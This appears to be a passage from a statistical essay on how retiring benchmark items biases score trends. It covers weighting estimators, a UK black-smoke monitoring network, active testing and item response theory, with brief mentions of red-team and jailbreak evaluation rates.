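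This definition can sometimes justify retirement. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts about political activities in another study's set of supposedly harmful prompts. Only one clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Removing the two allowed prompts would probably lower the measured success rate without any change in the model, but the lower rate would be closer to what the test was meant to measure.

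Retirement also weakens the evidence from a clean result, in which no probe succeeds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this evidence by comparing how likely the result would be under two possible harm rates. For n independent tries, the ratio is

[(1 − higher rate)/(1 − lower rate)]ⁿ.

If the true success rate is either 2% or 1%, seeing no successes on 1,000 probes multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 26,000. Seeing none on 20 probes multiplies them by only 1.2, so a tester who reduced the set to 20 probes and then saw no successes would learn almost nothing about which rate was correct.

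A high success rate doesn't by itself make a probe informative. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, so a failure gives no evidence about which kind of model was tested. If the procedure succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models but only 10% against safe ones, a single failure multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. Keeping the probes with the most past successes can favour the uninformative procedure over the informative one.

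Kaur also stresses that a harm rate depends on the testing procedure as well as the model. An adaptive adversary will try whatever seems most likely to work, including retired probes, and will invent new ones after each refusal. Because the adversary isn't drawing at random from a fixed set, testers can't determine that person's chance of success even from a complete archive of old probes, although they can use the archive to check whether known weaknesses have returned.

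OpenAI's newer jailbreak test is closer to this target because it simulates attackers who change their approach during a conversation. OpenAI reports how well the model resists them in the worst case. GPT-5.5 Instant did worse than GPT-5.3 Instant, but OpenAI calls the result directional rather than definitive and expects the comparison to change as it improves both the test and the models. Even a more realistic test can therefore produce an unstable series of results.

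### Would a very small safety test last?

Researchers have begun to use item response theory to build small safety tests, instead of just keeping the probes that succeeded in the past. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They estimated each item's difficulty and its *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of a safe response rises with a model's underlying tendency to give one.

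They found that the benchmarks measured three broad traits, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. For each trait, they chose a fixed test of 25 items. These tests predicted the full scores of held-out models better than random sets of the same size did. The typical error for refusal strictness was 0.047, against 0.062 for random sets, but the difference for contextual harm was small (0.065 against 0.067). When they chose items one at a time to suit each model, about ten items were enough to estimate the scores on several individual benchmarks, 97–99% fewer than in the full benchmarks. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

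*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026), a concurrent study of six safety benchmarks, reports similar, roughly hundredfold savings where discrimination varies widely between items, and smaller savings where it is more uniform.

Neither saving shows that the same items will work on later models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly used a random 75% of their models to choose items and the other 25% to test them, so the test models came from the same period as those used for selection. The researchers say that their results do not show that the items will remain informative for future models.

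Another of their checks suggests some caution even when comparing models from the same period. They split the models in half, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and measured those items' discrimination in the other. With ordinary estimation, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. A method that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68% and 76%, and the researchers used it for their main results.

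Items can also become less informative as later models pass them more often. In the study's statistical model, the information from an item is a²P(1 − P), where a is its discrimination and P is the chance of a safe response. An item that half of today's comparable models would pass is at its most informative, but if later models pass it 98% of the time, it provides only about a thirteenth as much information. Choosing items separately for each model helps only if the larger collection still contains items that the new models might fail.

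Before fitting their models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also removed items that nobody answered or on which every model had the same result, leaving 5,067. An item that all 192 models pass can't help to rank them, but it may reveal a new weakness in the next model. A more demanding check would be to choose items using only models released before a certain date, then test those items on later models. Others could try this with the data the researchers have released.

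## Can the surviving items be reweighted to stand for the retired ones?

The remaining items can still represent the full test if each also counts for similar items that the maintainers retired. When too few young people answer a survey, pollsters similarly give extra weight to those who did. *Inverse-probability weighting* gives each kept item a weight of one divided by its probability of being kept. An item that had a one-in-four chance of staying therefore counts four times, once for itself and three times for similar retired items.

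### Why the weights remove the bias

Suppose the full benchmark has N items. Let yᵢ be a new model's score on item i, πᵢ the item's retention probability, and Rᵢ an indicator that is 1 if the maintainers kept the item and 0 if they retired it. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which two American survey statisticians published in 1952, is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ Rᵢyᵢ/πᵢ.

Retired items contribute zero to the sum, so their scores aren't needed. The estimate is still unbiased. If the retirement were repeated many times with the same probabilities, item i would survive in a share πᵢ of the repeats and contribute yᵢ/πᵢ each time it survived. Its average contribution would be πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ, the same as if the maintainers had always kept it. Adding these average contributions for all N items and dividing by N gives the average score of the full set.

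This argument requires correct retention probabilities, all above zero, but no statistical model of the scores. It also assumes that the scores are *missing at random*, meaning that, given the recorded history that determined the probabilities, whether an item was retained does not depend on its new score.

Suppose the maintainers in the ten-item example keep one of the four easy items, chosen at random, along with the four medium and two hard ones. The plain average of these seven items in year 2 is 63.8%. Counting the easy item four times gives (4 × 96.4 + 4 × 75 + 2 × 25)/10 = 73.6%, which is the average of all ten items.

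The match is exact only because the easy items all have the same score. Suppose instead that the new model always solved three of them but solved the fourth only 60% of the time, so that the full-set average was 71%. The estimate would be 75% if the maintainers had kept one of the three reliable items and 59% if they had kept the fourth. The method is unbiased, since the estimates average 71% over the four equally likely choices, but any single estimate is off by either 4 or 12 percentage points.

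### What to divide by

The estimates can be much worse if the number of surviving items also depends on chance. Suppose the maintainers decide separately on each easy item and give each a 25% chance of staying. They will keep one on average, but they may keep none or all four. The table shows three ways to estimate the full-set score in each case (all figures in per cent):

| Easy items kept | Chance | Weight successes, divide by N | Weight failures, divide by N | Divide by the sum of the weights |
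|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6 | 35.0 | 75.0 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 42.2 | 73.6 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| 2 | 21.1 | 112.1 | 72.1 | 80.1 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 150.7 | 70.7 | 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 189.3 | 69.3 | 86.0 |
| Average over all cases | | 73.6 | 73.6 | 70.7 |

Applied to success rates, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator is correct on average but often gives an impossible score above 100%. The last column avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N:

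estimate = (Σ Rᵢyᵢ/πᵢ) / (Σ Rᵢ/πᵢ).

*Causal predictive inference and target trial emulation* (2022) uses a version of this, the Hájek estimator, as a simple example of inverse-probability weighting. The estimate is a weighted average of the surviving scores, so it always stays within their range. But it has a small bias, about 3 points here, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

The middle column applies the Horvitz-Thompson formula to failure rates and subtracts the result from 100%. This estimate is also unbiased, and it stays between 69% and 75%. The easy items have high weights but almost no failures, so gaining or losing one hardly changes the total. Zidek and colleagues note the same advantage for pollution readings. When the chance of keeping a site is proportional to its reading, every surviving site contributes about the same amount to the sum, and the estimate varies less.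 Failure rates are like pollution readings in a benchmark that retires its easy items, because items with higher failure rates are more likely to be kept.

Dividing by N, as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator does, also makes the estimate depend on where the scale starts. For example, the estimated success and failure rates should add up to 1. They always do with the Hájek estimator, but with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator they do only if the weights happen to add up to N.

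### Learning the weights from past closures

Officials didn't choose at random which sites to close in the UK's smoke monitoring network, so an analyst has to estimate each site's probability of being kept from the record of closures. Zidek and colleagues took their 624 sites from 1970 as the target population and left out the few that opened later.

For each year, their method compares the sites that stayed open with those that closed, using a logistic regression:

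log-odds of staying open = α + β × (site's last reading − average last reading).

The regression that supplies the weights is also a test for selective closure. β is zero if closures did not depend on the readings, which are logarithms of the smoke concentration, and positive if cleaner sites were more likely to close.

Suppose β is 1 and a site with an average reading has a 95% chance of staying open, which is odds of 19 to 1. The odds are then proportional to the smoke concentration, so a site with half the average concentration has a 90.5% chance of staying open and a site with twice the average has a 97.4% chance.

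A site still running in 1996 has survived every earlier round of closures, so the method multiplies together its yearly probabilities of staying open. This assumes that, given the readings, one year's decision is independent of the next. The method then divides each surviving site's 1996 value by that site's product, adds up the results and divides the total by 624.

Small differences in a site's yearly chance of survival produce large differences in its weight over 25 years. A site with a 98% chance of surviving each year has a 60% chance of surviving all 25, so its weight is about 1.7. A site with a 90% yearly chance has only a 7% chance of lasting that long, so its weight is about 14. Small errors in the estimated yearly chance also have large effects. If the true chance is 90% but the regression estimates 88%, the weight rises from about 14 to 24, and if it estimates 92%, the weight falls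 to about 8.

Suppose a network starts with 100 clean sites at 5 µg/m³ and 100 smoky sites at 15 µg/m³, for an average of 10. With those yearly chances, about 7 clean sites and 60 smoky ones will still be running after 25 years. Their unweighted average is 14.0 µg/m³. The weighted average is 9.9 if the analyst divides by the original 200 sites, or 10.0 if they divide by the sum of the weights.

Now suppose that, by bad luck, only 4 clean sites survive. The Hájek estimate rises to 11.4, as expected after losing clean sites. The Horvitz-Thompson estimate falls to 8.8, because the total weight drops from 197 to 155 while the divisor stays at 200. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator is still unbiased over many repeats, but a real network goes through the process only once.

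Unequal weights also reduce precision. By a standard approximation, an average over the 67 survivors, with weights of 14 and 1.7, is only about as precise as an average over 25 equally weighted sites. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) describes the same trade-off in selecting training examples, where correct weights remove the bias but add variance.

### A test on simulated networks

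Zidek and colleagues first tried the method on simulated pollution, where they knew the true average. They generated 25 years of readings at 1,000 sites, with smoke spreading either from a single source or from three cities. Levels fell over time, by half at the most polluted places and by a tenth at the cleanest. For each year, they chose which sites to keep, with a mild or strong preference for high readings. They then fitted the yearly regressions using only the readings from sites still running.

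The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each combination. The plain averages were too high in all four, and far too high when the preference was strong. The weighted averages were so close to the true ones that their lines mostly overlap on the graphs.

They also tried two simpler ways of filling the gaps. One carried each closed site's last reading forward unchanged. The other fitted a straight line to the site's past readings and extended it, replacing any negative predictions with zero. The table shows how far each method overestimated the average in the final year:

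| Simulated network | Last reading carried forward | Straight line extended |
|---|---|---|
| One source, mild preference | 16% | 34% |
| One source, strong preference | 14% | 18% |
| Three cities, mild preference | 8% | 1% |
| Three cities, strong preference | 11% | 7% |

Carrying values forward fails because it keeps a closed site at its last recorded level while the air there continues to improve. In the ten-item example, it would leave the retired easy items at 90% and give a year-2 average of 71% instead of 73.6%. The straight line works well if the real decline is close to straight, as it was with three cities and a mild preference. Otherwise, it can be worse than carrying values forward.

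The simulated conditions are favourable to weighting. Every possible site was in the network at the start and had some chance of surviving, and the official's choices depended only on readings that the statistician could see. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they held in the UK.

A growing network is harder to handle. A site that is running in year 2 was either chosen in year 1, or passed over then and chosen later, so its overall probability is

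π₁ + (1 − π₁) × π₂.

If a site has a 5% chance of being added in year 1 and, if it isn't, a 10% chance in year 2, its chance of being added by the end of year 2 is 14.5%, and its weight is the inverse of that, about 7. Estimating the year-2 chance requires guessing the readings in places that had no monitor, because officials also considered those places and passed them over. In simulations that started with 50 random sites and added 10 a year, weighting still greatly reduced the bias. For a benchmark that adds new items, the equivalent would be to estimate a model's scores on all the questions the maintainers could have added but didn't.

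An analyst who has no record of when monitors opened and closed can try to infer the weights from the monitors' locations. Hsiao and Waller (2025) do this in *Inverse sampling intensity weighting for preferential sampling adjustment*. They estimate how densely the monitors cover each part of a region, then give less weight to readings from densely monitored areas when fitting a spatial model. They present this as a simpler and faster alternative to modelling the pollution and the choice of sites jointly.

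### The correction for the UK network

Between 1970 and 1996, the number of sites in the study fell from 624 to 193. The estimates of average black smoke for two of the years, in µg/m³, differ widely between methods:

| Method | 1972 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites still running, unadjusted | 50.6 | 9.8 |
| Last reading carried forward | – | 19.1 |
| Trend line for each closed site | 60.5 | 2.4 |
| Weighted by retention probability | 48 | 1.1 |

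Few sites had closed by 1972, so weighting made little difference. The trend lines gave a much higher figure than the other methods, which is one reason Zidek and colleagues considered them too crude. All four methods start from the same readings and differ only in how they treat the missing ones, yet for 1996 the highest estimate is about 17 times the lowest.

Zidek and colleagues also estimated how many of the 624 sites would have exceeded the European guide value of 34 µg/m³. For 1974, applying the share of running sites above that value to all 624 gives 211, and weighting reduces this to 189. Sites above the guide value therefore received, on average, about 10% less weight than they would have under equal weighting. Weighting later made a larger proportional difference, reducing the estimate from 18 to 9 in 1982 and from 12 to 3 in 1988, though few sites were above the guide value by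 then.

### Is 1.1 believable?

The estimate of 1.1 µg/m³ would mean that the unadjusted average was almost nine times too high. This is possible because Zidek and colleagues averaged logarithms, which gives a *geometric mean*, and this can fall much further than an ordinary average when some values are close to zero. The ordinary average for all 624 sites would be at least 3.0 µg/m³ because of the 193 running sites, even if the 431 closed sites had no smoke at all.

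The closed sites would have needed a geometric mean of about 0.4 µg/m³ in 1996, roughly a twenty-fourth of the level at the surviving sites, to bring the geometric mean across all 624 sites to 1.1 µg/m³. But Shaddick and Zidek's coefficients imply that levels at the permanent sites were only about 40% higher than at the others after thirty years.

Another possible explanation is how the weights were applied. The published formula divides by the original number of sites rather than the sum of the weights. It averages the logarithm of each reading's ratio to 78 µg/m³, roughly the average level when the network began, so a site at 9.8 µg/m³ has a value of log(9.8/78) = −2.07. If all the sites had this reading and the weights added up to 624, the original number of sites, the average would be −2.07, which converts back to 9.8 µg/m³.

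If the weights added up to twice the number of sites, the average would be −4.15, which converts back to 1.2 µg/m³. A total of 2.05 times the number of sites would give exactly 1.1. Excess weight alone could therefore produce almost the whole correction, even if the closed sites had been no cleaner than the rest.

The direction of this error depends on the choice of 78 as the reference value. If the researchers had divided the readings by 1 µg/m³ instead, doubling the total weight would have turned 9.8 into 96, and the mistake would have been obvious. Dividing by the sum of the weights would have given 9.8 with either reference value.

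A total that large is plausible after 25 years of multiplied probabilities. A single surviving site with an estimated retention probability of 1 in 624 would add 624 to the total. This explanation comes from arithmetic on the published figures and is not a finding by Zidek and colleagues. Only the actual weights for 1996 could confirm it.

One of the counts is also hard to reconcile with the formula. If at least 193 sites were running in 1988, an unadjusted figure of 12 means at least four sites exceeded the guide value. Each weight is one divided by a probability, so it must be at least 1, and four weights can't add up to 3. Perhaps the researchers rescaled the weights for the counts, or the number of sites with usable data fell that year.

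Zidek and colleagues acknowledge that the standard error bands for their estimator would leave out the uncertainty in the weights, and they give no bands for the UK averages. Watson and colleagues later used a joint model and also found selective closure in this network, but the model barely changed the average across the monitored sites. There is good evidence that officials tended to close cleaner sites, so the unadjusted 9.8 is probably somewhat too high, but the estimate of 1.1 is not a reliable guide to how much.

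### Items that could never have survived

Weighting fails if the maintainers retire every item above a fixed score. In the original ten-item example, the four easy items had a retention probability of 0, so their weights, one divided by zero, are undefined. The six survivors each have a weight of 1, so the Hájek estimate is 58.3%, the same misleading figure as the plain average, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of the success rate is 35%.

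A logistic regression might not reveal the problem, because its estimates would correctly show that the remaining items had been almost certain to survive, giving them weights close to 1. A better check is whether the weights add up to roughly the original number of items. Here they add up to 6 instead of 10. For the smoke network, they should add up to about 624.

Benchmark maintainers often retire every item that meets a given criterion. For example, the Artificial Analysis index no longer includes any of the CritPt problems that the leading models always solved, so none is left to represent the others. The US closure rules permit closure without requiring it, so some clean monitors may stay open and could be weighted to represent the closed ones. However, the reason they stay open may also make them unusual.

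A strict retirement rule can still be slightly random, because a model's results vary by chance. If maintainers retire every item that a model passes on all five tries, an item that the model solves 90% of the time has a 41% chance of surviving, and one that it solves 99% of the time has a 5% chance. If the maintainers knew these true success rates, they could weight the survivors by the inverse of their chance of surviving, or about 2.4 and 20. In practice they would have to estimate the rates, and an item that the model always solves would still have no chance of surviving.

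Small revisions also provide little data for a regression that estimates how retention depended on past scores. METR, for example, removed only 15 tasks. Weighting makes sense only for retired items that still belong in the target population. If the maintainers remove an item because it has no correct answer, they should take it out of N and recalculate the earlier scores without it.

### Setting limits on the missing scores

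When no weight exists, it may still be possible to say how high or low the full-set average could be. If r is the share of items retired, and their average score must now lie between L and U, then the full-set average lies between

(1 − r) × survivors' mean + r × L and (1 − r) × survivors' mean + r × U.

Without any assumption about the retired items, L is 0% and U is 100%. In the ten-item example, the year-2 average could then be anywhere from 35% to 75%, a range too wide to be much use. But the easy items scored 90% in year 1. If they can't have become harder for the new model, their average is now between 90% and 100%, and the full-set average is between 71% and 75%. The true figure is 73.6%. Even the low end of that range is a rise of at least 13 points, although the published series rose by only 0.3.

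The method works well here because the retired items had little room to improve. If the maintainers had instead retired the two hard items, which each had a year-1 score of 10%, the year-2 average could be anywhere between 70.6% and 88.6% under the same assumption. That range is more than four times as wide as the one here, even though half as many items would have been retired.

The lower limit could be too high for two reasons. Luck may have raised a 90% score based on a few tries, since the maintainers retired these items because of their high scores. If the true rate was 85%, the lower limit drops to 69%. A new model can also get worse at an old task, as Claude Mythos Preview did on ordinary requests about controlled substances. If the new model's score on the retired items could be as low as 80%, the range becomes 67–75%.

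Carrying values forward gives a poor estimate of the smoke level in 1996 but, by the same reasoning, a reasonable upper limit. If no closed site became smokier after it closed, the average can't have been above 19.1 µg/m³. For benchmark scores that can only improve, it gives a lower limit.

Narrower limits require new measurements. Zidek and colleagues say their method works best when some sites of every kind are still running. If some kinds are missing and too little is known about how officials chose the sites, the researchers see no alternative to adding monitors, possibly temporary ones. A benchmark maintainer has an easier task because retired items usually still exist. Running the new model on one of the four easy items, picked at random, would restore the weight of four and the estimate of 73.6%. Maintainers who plan such random checks in advance also know the retention probabilities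 exactly.

### Choosing items with known probabilities

In *active testing*, evaluators favor the items likely to be most informative about a model, then use weights to remove the resulting bias. Computer scientists developed the method for cases where checking each answer is expensive. Like preferential retirement, it makes some items more likely to be used than others, but evaluators set those probabilities themselves and draw items at random, so they don't have to estimate the weights from past decisions.

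Suppose that a pool has 100 items. A model always solves 80 of them and fails half of the other 20, so its true error rate is 10%. An evaluator who can afford ten tries suspects which 20 items are hard, and makes each of them 16 times as likely to come up as an easy one. Each try then has a 4% chance of landing on a given hard item and a 0.25% chance of landing on a given easy one. (To keep the example simple, the same item can come up more than once.)

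On average, the model fails four of the ten tries, an apparent error rate of 40%. But each hard item was four times as likely to come up as it would have been in an even draw, so each failure should count as a quarter of a failure. That brings the average estimate back to 10%. The typical error of the estimate is 3.9 points, compared with 9.5 points for ten even draws, because more of the tries go to items the model might fail.

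Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, adapted a weighting formula for the usual case in which no item comes up twice. If the evaluators pick M items one at a time from a pool of N, the error on the m-th pick gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × q) − 1),

where q is the chance that this pick would land on that item. In an even draw, q is 1/(N − m + 1), so every weight is 1. When the evaluators pick 10 items from 100, an item with twice the even chance gets a weight of 0.55 if it comes up first and 0.5 if it comes up last. An item with half the even chance gets 1.91 or 2. If they eventually test the whole pool, all the weights are 1, because there is nothing left to correct for.

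The selection probabilities may depend on earlier results, including those from the same test. Kossen and colleagues show that the estimate is most precise when the chance of picking an item is proportional to the model's expected error on it. In the example, an evaluator who knew which ten items the model fails could pick only from those, and a single pick would give an estimate of exactly 10%. Real evaluators have to predict the errors, usually with a second model called a *surrogate*. A poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every item the model might fail has some chance of being picked.

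Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation active testing needs enough to make it practical for language models. They gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt instead of retraining it after each pick. On four text-classification tasks, active testing typically reduced the estimate's error by 32% compared with random testing, for the same number of labelled items. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate was also good enough to choose items for a model ten times its size.

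Their method can also choose items from a benchmark whose answers are all known, when the main expense is running the new model. The evaluators then favour items on which the surrogate did badly. Maintainers who retire solved items also want to avoid spending money on questions that current models answer correctly, but the evaluators still sample easy items occasionally and give those items more weight.

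With those large weights, a failure on an easy item in the 100-item example would count four times and add 40 points to the estimated error rate. Such failures are rare if the items are sound, but a wrong answer key can produce one when the model answered correctly. Berrada and colleagues found that active testing performed poorly in one case, when a large surrogate chose items for a model of the same size from a set of film-review sentences, and they traced the problem to a large number of wrong labels. They also devised a way to estimate the error from a single run, but its nominal 95% intervals contained the true error only 88% of the time.

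Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, use earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative about a new model. In the best cases, they match the precision of testing on randomly chosen questions with a fifth as many questions. Their method still worked when some of the earlier results were missing. The confidence intervals are valid in large samples because they treat the benchmark as a fixed population and correct for how they chose the questions.

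*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports a smaller gain, with 22.9% less expert labelling on average for the same precision. It builds on Neyman allocation, a survey-sampling rule that divides a population into groups and samples more heavily from those with more variable results.

For items a model either passes or fails, the rule makes the number of tries per item proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate in the group. In year 2 of the ten-item example, an easy item at 96.4% should get 43% as many tries as a medium item at 75%. At a success rate of 99.9%, it should get 7% as many, and only an item the model is certain to pass or fail should get none.

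## Is the bias gone if every past result is kept and modelled?

Weighting uses the surviving items' new results to represent those of the retired items. An analyst can instead use the retired items' old results to predict how a new model would do on them. This removes the bias if the maintainers chose what to retire using only recorded results, and the analyst keeps all of those results and models them correctly. The analyst doesn't need to know the retirement rule. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) sets out the conditions under which this works.

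### When the analyst can ignore the retirement rule

As with weighting, the main condition is that the scores are missing at random, which means that, given the recorded results, the chance of the gaps that occurred doesn't depend on what the missing scores would have been. The retirement itself need not be random. For example, a rule that retires every item the last model passed on all four tries meets the condition, because the recorded results alone determine which items are retired.

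Rubin also requires the parameters of the retirement rule to be *distinct* from those of the scores, so that knowing one set puts no limits on the other. If this is the only condition that fails, an analyst who ignores the rule loses some information, but the estimates are usually not biased.

Both conditions concern the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the recorded data for each possible value of the unknown parameters. Let θ stand for the abilities of the models and the difficulties of the items, and φ for the retirement rule. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, prove that the likelihood then splits into two factors:

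likelihood = P(pattern of retirement | recorded results; φ) × P(recorded results; θ).

The first factor doesn't contain θ, so it multiplies the likelihood of every value of θ by the same number. It can't change which value fits best, and the analyst can leave it out. Statisticians call a selection rule like this *ignorable*. If the maintainers had reacted to scores that are not in the record, the first factor would depend on those scores and could not be separated from the second.

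A plain average needs a much stronger condition, that the pattern of gaps doesn't depend on any results, recorded or not. In the earlier example of regression to the mean, a model with a 50% chance of success tried each of 1,600 items four times, and the maintainers retired the 100 items it passed every time. Its average score on the remaining 1,500 items rose from 46.7% in the first round to 50% in the second. If the analyst keeps the 400 passes on the retired items, the first round has 3,200 passes in 6,400 tries, which is also 50%. A likelihood model that treats all the items as equally hard, fitted to every result from both rounds, therefore shows no change.

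Rubin's definition covers only the gaps that occurred. Suppose maintainers would hide any item the new model fails, but this year it fails none, so nothing is missing. Under Rubin's definition, this year's scores are missing at random. A confidence interval, however, describes what would happen over many repeats, including those in which the maintainers do hide items. Seaman and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, which must hold for every pattern of gaps that could have occurred, and show that it is enough for the usual likelihood-based confidence intervals and tests to be valid. *Missing at random, likelihood ignorability and model completeness* (2004) proves that, for a broad class of statistical models, such inferences are valid only if the scores are missing at random.

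In these definitions, "missing at random" describes the analyst's model of the retirement, which may differ from what the maintainers did. Galati (2018), in *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference*, criticises the standard approach for requiring analysts to choose a full model of the missing data when they want to avoid using one.

### Predicting scores on the retired items

The simplest model for filling the gaps is the one-parameter model of item response theory, or Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to look for faulty items. It is easiest to use in terms of log-odds, as in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025):

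log(P/(1 − P)) = θ − z,

where P is the chance of success, θ is now just the ability of the AI model and z is the difficulty of the item. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual procedure for language models. Evaluators first estimate the difficulties from a table of past results, then estimate a new model's ability from its answers to items of known difficulty.

If the year-1 model's ability is set to 0 in the ten-item example, its scores of 90% on the easy items, 50% on the medium ones and 10% on the hard ones give difficulties of −2.20, 0 and 2.20. After the maintainers retire the easy items, the year-2 model scores 75% on the medium items (log-odds of 1.10) and 25% on the hard ones (log-odds of −1.10). Both results imply an ability of 1.10, so its odds of success on any given item are three times the year-1 model's.

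The model's predicted log-odds on an easy item are therefore 1.10 + 2.20 = 3.30, or a 96.4% chance of success. Averaging this prediction with the observed scores gives the correct figure for all ten items, 73.6%. Weighting couldn't produce this figure because no easy item had survived, and the Rasch model does so only by assuming that the odds on the easy items tripled too.

Nobody has run the new model on the easy items, so the surviving results can't confirm this. The table shows the error if the odds on the easy items changed by a different factor. The estimate is 73.6% in every row because the surviving results are the same.

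| Change in odds on the easy items | True score on easy items (%) | True average of all ten (%) | Error of the estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripled, as assumed | 96.4 | 73.6 | 0 |
| Rose by half | 93.1 | 72.2 | +1.3 |
| No change | 90.0 | 71.0 | +2.6 |
| Fell to a third | 75.0 | 65.0 | +8.6 |

The estimate can't be more than 1.4 points too low, because the new model can't score above 100% on the easy items. It can be too high by much more than that if the model has lost an old skill.

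These calculations also treat the scores as exact, and keeping old results doesn't make up for a lack of new ones. If the year-2 model tried each of the six surviving items only once, and the difficulties were known, an approximate 95% interval for the factor by which its odds changed would run from 0.5 to 19. With 100 independent tries per item, the interval would run from 2.5 to 3.6.

### How the conditions fail

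Benchmark maintainers may discard a retired item's old results along with the item. In the example with 1,600 items, this removes the 400 passes and brings back the false rise from 46.7% to 50%. The retirement rule hasn't changed, but it now depends on results that the analyst doesn't have. In the ten-item example, the analyst could still see from the six remaining items that the odds had tripled, but couldn't tell how easy the retired items were without their year-1 scores.

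Maintainers can also act on information that never enters the record. Suppose that 100 items have identical histories. The maintainers privately run a new model, which solves 75 of them, and retire 20 of the solved items as too easy. The published score is then 55 out of 80, or 68.8%. Because the record doesn't distinguish the retired items from the others, a statistical model fitted to it will predict 68.8% for the retired items, although the true score on them is 100%. Publishing the private run would restore the correct total of 75%. An unrecorded reason for retiring items causes no bias if it is unrelated to the missing scores, as when the licence for some of the material expires.

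Even with a complete record, the estimate can still be biased if the statistical model is wrong. One mistake is to give every item its own difficulty with no limit on how extreme it can be. In the example with 1,600 items, the 100 retired items have four passes out of four, so the best-fitting difficulty for each is infinitely low. The model then predicts 100% on those items in the second round, as if none of the passes were due to chance. Its prediction for the full set is 53.1%, when the true rate is 50%.

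The remedy is to treat the difficulties as draws from a common distribution, which pulls extreme estimates back towards typical values. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) does something similar by putting hierarchical priors on all its parameters. It also lets items differ in discrimination. If a model improves enough to triple its odds of answering a typical item correctly, its odds on an item with half the usual discrimination rise by a factor of only 1.73, because the gain in log-odds is halved. An analyst can estimate a retired item's discrimination only if several models of different ability took it before it was retired.

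Guessing causes another kind of error. Suppose all ten items are four-option questions, the percentages in the example are how often a model knows the answer, and it guesses otherwise. Its scores rise from 92.5% to 97.3% on easy items, from 62.5% to 81.3% on medium ones and from 32.5% to 43.8% on hard ones. If the maintainers retire the hard items, results on the remaining items suggest that the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of about 2.65. Applying that factor to the hard items predicts a score of 56%, about 12 points too high. Other versions of item response theory include a minimum score for guessing, or a maximum below 100%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites work on such a maximum, which could represent items that even the best model sometimes fails because of faulty grading.

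Assuming a single ability may also be too simple. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), a model with one underlying ability fitted the first version of a leaderboard from the AI company Hugging Face relatively poorly. One of the leaderboard's six benchmarks, TruthfulQA, appeared to measure something different from most of the others. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) warns that applying such a model to items from many subjects can let the subjects with the most items dominate the score. Retiring items can make this worse. If maintainers retire most of the mathematics questions, the estimated ability will mainly reflect other subjects, yet the analyst will use it to predict the missing mathematics scores.

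Benchmarks also often have far more items than models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites simulations of this situation as a reason to check whether a method can recover the items' parameters.

### Tests that choose questions from earlier answers

Designers of adaptive tests for people routinely deal with gaps of this kind, because a student's earlier answers determine which questions come next. *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026) considers new questions that testing companies try out during live tests. If the software assigns these according to a student's answers to the ordinary questions, the analysis of the new questions has to take those answers into account, because otherwise the missing results are not missing at random. The paper credits this point to earlier work, including a 1996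 study by Mislevy and Wu.

Suppose half the students have an 80% chance of answering a new question correctly and the other half have a 40% chance, so the average is 60%. If the software gives the question only to students who did well earlier, 80% of them will get it right. An analyst who sees only these answers and assumes the students were typical will judge the question easier than it is. An analyst who also has the earlier answers can see that the students were strong and allow for it.

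The same error can occur when evaluators run an expensive item only on the leading models. If they drop those models' other results, the item will look easier than it is.

A complete analysis fits the new and ordinary questions together. This is slow for large collections, and some tests have tens of thousands of questions. *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization* attempts to avoid this slow computation without dropping the earlier answers.

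*Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field, explains that the standard method, marginal maximum likelihood, can put all the questions on one scale even when students answer different sets, as long as the sets overlap enough. The method treats the students' abilities as draws from a distribution and estimates that distribution together with the questions' difficulties.

### A joint model of smoke and site selection

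For the UK smoke network, Watson and colleagues dropped the assumption that officials had acted only on recorded readings. They modelled smoke and the choice of sites together, so the choice could depend on the underlying smoke level, including at places and times without a reading. *Mitigating the effects of preferentially selected monitoring sites* (Shaddick, Zidek and Liu, 2016) had already used models of smoke across space and time to try to reduce the effect of selection on estimates of health risk.

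In simplified form, the joint model has two equations:

log smoke = national trend + regional deviation + site deviation + noise

log-odds of running = other influences + a × regional deviation + b × site deviation.

The deviations describe how a region or a site differs from the average, and they can change smoothly over time. The model treats them as *random effects*, meaning draws from a distribution. Both equations share these deviations, so a site's readings help explain why it stayed open, and knowing that a site closed helps estimate its smoke. After the first year, selection depends on the previous year's deviations, because officials couldn't have known the current year's smoke in advance.

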